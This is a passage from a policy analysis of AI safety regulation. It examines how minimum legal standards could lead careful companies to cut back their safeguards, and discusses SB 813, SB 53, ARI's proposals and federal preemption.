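A minimum standard could also give careful companies a reason to do less. In the earlier example, where the expected penalty was 15, a company with a reputational gain of 12 promised and delivered 0.48, while one with a gain of 8 delivered 0.32. Suppose a law requires 0.40, and customers, staff and legislators treat every company that complies as equally safe. Neither company then gains from exceeding the minimum, so both deliver 0.40.

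The average is unchanged, but the weaker company has improved by a quarter and the stronger one has declined by a sixth. This may be a good trade for catastrophic risk, because a careful company's extra safeguards don't protect anyone from a careless company's model. It would be a bad trade if the careful company also had by far the most dangerous model.

The result depends on outsiders losing interest once they hear that a company complies. Lawmakers can try to prevent that by making performance above the minimum visible. California's SB 813 at one stage paired minimum compliance standards with an "advanced" tier, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Courts can help too. ARI wants companies that comply with a federal law to have no immunity from lawsuits, so that a developer that met the minimum but ignored a cheap and obvious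 safeguard could still be found negligent.

ARI's proposal to build standards from companies' best commitments could discourage companies from publishing, or even making, ambitious commitments that regulators might then make compulsory. Critics fear that SB 53 will weaken commitments in a similar way, though in that case companies would be avoiding a present penalty rather than a future rule. An agency could reduce the risk by basing its standards on tests of which safeguards work, or by giving companies some credit for new safeguards they develop.

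Federal preemption would create another kind of ceiling, because states could not require more than the national minimum even if it proved too low. Newsom has asked Congress to treat California's rules as "a floor, not a ceiling". ARI would allow preemption only after Congress enacts a strong federal framework, and only for the specific functions that framework covers.
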